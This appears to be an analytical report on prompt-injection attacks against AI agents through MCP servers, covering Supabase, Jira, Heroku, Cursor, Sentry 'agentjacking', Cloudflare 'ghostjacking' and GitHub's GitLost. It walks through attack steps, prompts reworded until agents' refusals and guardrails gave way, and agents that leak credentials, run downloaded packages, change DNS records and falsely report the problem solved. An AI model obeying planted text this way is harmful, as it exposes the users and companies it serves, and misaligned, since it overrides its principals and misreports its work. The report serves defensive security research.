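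Tansive's developer put a filter in front of Supabase's server, a simpler separation that does work with Cursor. The filter gives the agent a role and checks each SQL command against it. An application developer's agent may not access the keys, and the filter rejected its attempt to read them. An operations engineer's agent may read the keys but is not supposed to read tables with customers' text. However, the published configuration bars it from reading the messages but not the tickets, so a ticket title written by a customer could still reach an agent with access to the keys. Tansive acknowledged that ordinary Postgres roles could enforce the same restrictions in this case.

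### The server's settings in 2026

In September 2025, Supabase said that it had never hosted an MCP server and only published the code. By July 2026 it ran a hosted server, and its README directed most clients there. Supabase recommends read-only mode and a limit to one project as defaults. The server addresses in its dashboard and setup documentation include both settings, but the one in the README's sample configuration includes neither, so developers who copy it start without those protections.

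| Setting | With the bare address | Supabase's advice | Effect on the 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Off | Turn on | Blocks the insert, but the keys stay readable |
| Limit to one project | Off | Turn on | None, because tickets and keys shared a database |
| Tool groups | Seven of eight on | Enable only what is needed | None while the database tools are on |
| Manual approval | Set in the client | Keep on | Stops it if the developer notices the query |

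Only the file storage group is off by default, to reduce the number of tools. The September post had also promised a "production mode" that would restrict risky behaviour around real customer data, and access tokens with permissions for particular tools and data. Neither is among the three options in the July 2026 README. The PostgREST server is available separately for developers who want to connect their own users to an app.

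Separate development databases have become easier to use, though not for everyone. Supabase's branching tools can create a development copy of a project's structure, but they are experimental and require a paid plan. Developers can also run Supabase on their own computers, where the MCP server offers fewer tools. In February 2026, Supabase announced that it had become an official connector for Claude and invited developers to "manage your entire database infrastructure by telling Claude what you need". Doing this with a live application connects an agent to production data, which Supabase had told developers five months earlier never to do.

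## June 2025 to 2026: the same attack in other products

In demonstrations in the summer of 2025, three security companies showed that attacks like those on GitHub's and Supabase's servers also worked on other products. Cato Networks' *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes an attack on a support desk built on Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking tasks and tickets. Tramlines targeted Heroku, which runs web applications for developers. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on Jira combined with Cursor.

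| Case | Where the text was | Tools misused | Result | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian (Cato, June) | A customer's support ticket | Jira tools that read and edit tickets | Internal data appeared in the customer's ticket | None in Cato's post |
| Heroku (Tramlines, June) | An app's logs | The tool that transfers an app | The attacker became the app's owner | None known |
| Jira with Cursor (Zenity, August) | A Jira ticket | Cursor's file search and web requests, Jira comments | An access token left the code repository | Known issue; connect only to trusted content |

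The Heroku attacker gained control of an application. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a Heroku tool that transfers an app and needs only the app's name and the recipient's email address or team name. The current user must own the app or administer its team, and the recipient must have a Heroku account. A developer's agent meets the first condition, and an attacker can easily meet the second. Because the attacker took the app rather than a copy of its data, the attack falls outside the lethal trifecta, and a filter that looks for private data in outgoing calls would find none. Heroku could leave this tool out of the server with little inconvenience to developers, who rarely give an app away and can do so by hand.

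Atlassian's server was about a month old when Cato attacked it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. A support engineer asked an agent to process a ticket, and the agent used the engineer's access to copy internal data into the ticket. Willison (2025) recognised the lethal trifecta again. The Cato researchers also found many companies' support portals with a simple web search, but the search couldn't show which companies let an agent read the tickets.

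They described another attack without carrying it out. A planted ticket would make the agent comment on every open issue with a link to a malicious page that looked like an internal document. The victim would be a colleague who clicked the link, even one who had never used an agent. Cato recommended blocking or flagging MCP calls that create, add or edit anything, which its own product can do. Blocking these calls would have prevented both attacks, but like read-only mode, it would also keep the agent from answering tickets.

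### Refusals and rewording in Cursor

Marina Simakov of Zenity published the Cursor case on 1 August 2025, according to Snyk Labs (2025). Simakov first planted a ticket that asked for the keys stored in a code repository. Cursor refused, citing good security practice. Simakov then reworded the ticket to avoid naming credentials, and Cursor found an access token and sent it out.

In the second test, Simakov tried to steal dummy cloud credentials he had created elsewhere on the computer. Cursor refused several versions of the attack before one worked. The agent then searched the local folders, found the credentials and prepared a web request containing them. Cursor's protection for external files was on but did not stop the agent from reading the credentials. Simakov had switched off auto-run, the setting that lets Cursor act without approval, so the request could not be sent until he approved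 it.

Zenity calls the attack "0click", which is true only in the sense that the victim doesn't have to open a link. A developer still has to ask Cursor to deal with the ticket while auto-run is on. Neither the request nor the setting is unusual, and Zenity considers auto-run a common choice.

On 30 June 2025, three days after Zenity reported the problem, Cursor's team advised users to review each MCP server and install only those that access trusted content. This advice is hard to apply to Jira, because a company's own ticket system looks trustworthy. But many companies automatically copy customers' emails into Jira from a support system such as Zendesk, so a stranger can write a ticket without a Jira account. Zenity's advice is more useful because it tells users to check whether any of a server's data originally came from outside the company.

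### A fake error report that runs code

In June 2026, the company Tenet Security used the attack on other people's agents, whereas earlier researchers had tested it on their own accounts. The company used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications so that developers can fix bugs. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls the technique "agentjacking".

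Anyone can submit a report to Sentry because the key for doing so, called a Data Source Name (DSN), is visible in the web page's source. The page includes the key so that a visitor's browser can send a report when the site's code crashes there. Sentry describes the key as safe to publish because it lets people add reports but not read them. That was a reasonable judgement while only people read the reports, because a fake one would mostly have wasted a developer's time.

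With a coding agent, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker copies the key and sends Sentry an invented error. The attacker controls the error message and most of the other fields.
2. A developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry.
3. The agent calls Sentry's MCP server, which returns the invented error along with any real ones. Its formatting imitates Sentry's own advice on how to resolve a problem.
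4. The agent follows the advice and runs a command in the developer's terminal. The command downloads a package from npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, and runs it with the developer's permissions.

A read-only mode on Sentry's server would not stop the attack, because the server only has to deliver text. The harm is done through the coding agent's terminal, which the agent needs for ordinary work such as running tests. Once the package is running, the attacker no longer needs the model, because the package's own code can search the machine for cloud keys and GitHub tokens and send them to the attacker.

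An approval prompt could stop the command, but the blog post *Agentjacking* (2026) points out that the planted step was designed to look like a normal fix, and fixing a bug often involves installing a package.

### What Tenet counted

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept an invented error. Only those that had connected an agent to Sentry could be attacked this way, and the count does not show how many had done so.

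Tenet also reported that more than 100 agents acted on its planted errors, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* instead reports agents at more than 100 organisations, a slightly different claim because one company can run several agents.

The best-known figure is a success rate of 85%, but accounts differ on which coding assistants it covers. The Hacker News (2026) reports it as the rate "against injected errors" across several widely used assistants. *Agentjacking* also describes it as a share of attack attempts, across Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Callahan (2026) applies it to Claude Code alone, in a separate article with the same main title, *Agentjacking*.

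The 85% is probably the chance that an agent runs the command once it has read the planted error. It cannot be a share of the 2,388 exposed organisations, because that would mean about 2,000 successes. It is most likely a share of the planted errors, but it is unclear whether Tenet counted errors that no agent opened. If it did, nearly every organisation it tried must have had an agent reading its Sentry reports, which seems implausible. A company's overall risk also depends on whether an attacker picks it and whether its developers use an agent to read Sentry reports.

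### Why the field test counts for more

Some developers on Hacker News had objected to the researchers' set-ups in the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations. Much of that objection does not apply to Tenet's field test, because staff at real organisations had connected their own agents to Sentry and allowed them to run commands.

According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, the harmless package that the agents downloaded examined environment variables, where developers often keep keys, and checked the sizes of files that usually hold credentials. It then sent a summary, labelled as a security scan, to Tenet's server. That is good evidence that a malicious package in the same place could have taken the credentials.

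Tenet also reported that agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Given this result, a warning like the one Supabase's server adds to query results is a poor last line of defence for an agent that can run commands, though it may still help.

Tenet, like the earlier researchers, has a commercial interest. It sells security for AI agents, and it concluded that the only place left to catch the attack is in the agent while it runs. It has also released agent-jackstop, a free set of settings for Cursor and Claude Code. Callahan reports that the settings require a person's approval before the agent runs a command that came from an external tool.

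### Sentry's reply

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June 2026. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry pointed instead to the companies that make the models and to software placed between its service and the agent. This account of Sentry's position comes from Tenet, and *Agentjacking* noted in mid-June that Sentry had published no statement of its own.

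Sentry added a filter across its whole service that blocks a particular string from Tenet's test. The filter stops attackers who copy Tenet's example word for word, but attackers who write different text will get past it.

Sentry's refusal is partly justified. Sentry cannot make the key secret without losing reports from browsers, and, like a bug tracker, it cannot delete every instruction from its reports. But the planted text was also more credible because it imitated Sentry's own formatting, and Sentry controls how its MCP server presents a report. It could strip the formatting from outsiders' text and keep its own advice clearly separate in the result. This would make the attack harder but not prevent it, because a model might still follow a plain-text instruction.

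### Firewall logs and a second AI

On 9 August 2026, Tenet's researchers presented a follow-up called "ghostjacking" at the security conference DEF CON. It also works through MCP connections, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. One version uses Cloudflare, whose firewall filters traffic to websites.

*“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a request the firewall is certain to block. The firewall blocks the request and copies it word for word into the log. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the attacker's text as a genuine finding. It then changes the company's DNS records, which determine where web traffic and email for a domain go, and reports the problem as solved. The attacker can then receive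 the company's email. As in the Heroku case, the agent gives the attacker control and does not need to send out any data itself.

The researchers found a similar weakness in the monitoring service Datadog, along with more than 2,700 public keys that an attacker could use to plant a false alert. They also returned to Sentry and exploited its own AI, Seer. Seer read the fake report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, which the coding agent then trusted. This is a problem for defences that judge text by its author, because the attacker's text reaches the coding agent as the output of an official tool. To catch it, a filter would have to trace the text back through Seer to its origin.

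Coker's article opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from June. Cloudflare runs in 42% of those companies and Datadog in 48%, but a company can use either product without having an agent that reads the product's logs and has permission to change anything.

Tenet advises companies to block agents' outgoing network connections by default, which would stop the download in the Sentry attack. Blocking them would probably not stop the DNS change, because the agent makes that change through its connection to Cloudflare, which the company must leave open for the agent to work. Requiring a person to approve each change would help more, at least if the approval request showed the new address.

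### GitLost: an agent that nobody had to ask

In all these cases a person gave the agent a task. GitLost, a demonstration by Sasi Levi of Noma Security published on 6 July 2026, worked without that step. It used GitHub's Agentic Workflows and targeted Noma's own test repositories.

The attack depended on the workflow's configuration. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and its agent read the issue's title and body. The agent could reply with a comment and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Without that read access, it would have had nothing private to post.

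Levi opened an issue in a public repository and worded it as a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of one public and one private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. Levi reported that other triggers worked too, so assigning issues by hand would not reliably prevent the attack.

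GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this kind of leak, but Levi varied the request until one version got past them. Simakov had done much the same with Cursor a year earlier.

Levi describes the attack without naming the software that carried the agent's calls. GitHub's MCP server is a likely candidate, since maintainers can set its lockdown mode for Agentic Workflows, but the case doesn't prove that the server has a weakness. The attack depended on the workflow's access to other repositories. If the workflow had been restricted to the public repository, which GitHub allows, the agent would have had no private file to fetch.

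The main difference between GitLost and the May 2025 attack is who could have intervened. Claude Desktop showed its user a dialog before each call. An agent that runs automatically has no user watching, so any check has to be built into the workflow before the issue arrives.

### How often current agents obey

In the most recent measurement among these cases, from August, Tenet's attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code in the configuration that Cloudflare recommends. If that means ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The result shows that the agent did not reliably resist the attack, but it is too imprecise to compare with the 85% from June.

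*Agentjacking* also collects rates from earlier academic tests. In one, instructions planted in a code editor's configuration files worked 69% of the time in Cursor with Claude 4 and 77% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another, MCPTox, covered 45 working MCP servers and found a success rate of up to 72.8%. The tests used different attacks and planted the text in different places, so these numbers are not evidence that agents became easier to fool between 2025 and 2026.

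Researchers also push the rates up by refining their attacks. Simakov and Levi both discarded versions that the agent refused. A rate measured after such refinement applies to a practised attacker with a tested text, and a careless attacker's first attempt would presumably succeed less often. That rate is still the better guide for a company deciding what to connect, because nothing in these cases prevented the researchers from trying again.

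### The search for attacks in the wild

No researcher or vendor appears to have confirmed a case in which a criminal planted text in a service and a legitimate MCP server delivered it to a victim's agent. In June 2026, CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* said it was unclear whether attackers had used the Sentry technique.

One apparent exception is a Tech Jacks Solutions warning of "active exploitation" through 21 June 2026, but it may only describe Tenet's field test. The warning accompanies a summary of Tenet's research, and Tenet was planting errors at real organisations that month, in a validation period that Hackread says ended on 17 June.

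Customer data has leaked through an MCP server without any planted text. In June 2025 the software company Asana announced that a bug in its server had exposed customer data to other organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the Atlassian case. This was a real incident, but the cause was an ordinary bug that a programmer could fix.

A criminal who copied the Sentry attack would probably leave more evidence than one who stole data through a support ticket. The fake error would stay in Sentry until someone deleted it, and the downloaded package might still be on the victim's machine. Companies that have connected an agent to Sentry can therefore check old error reports for instructions to install something.
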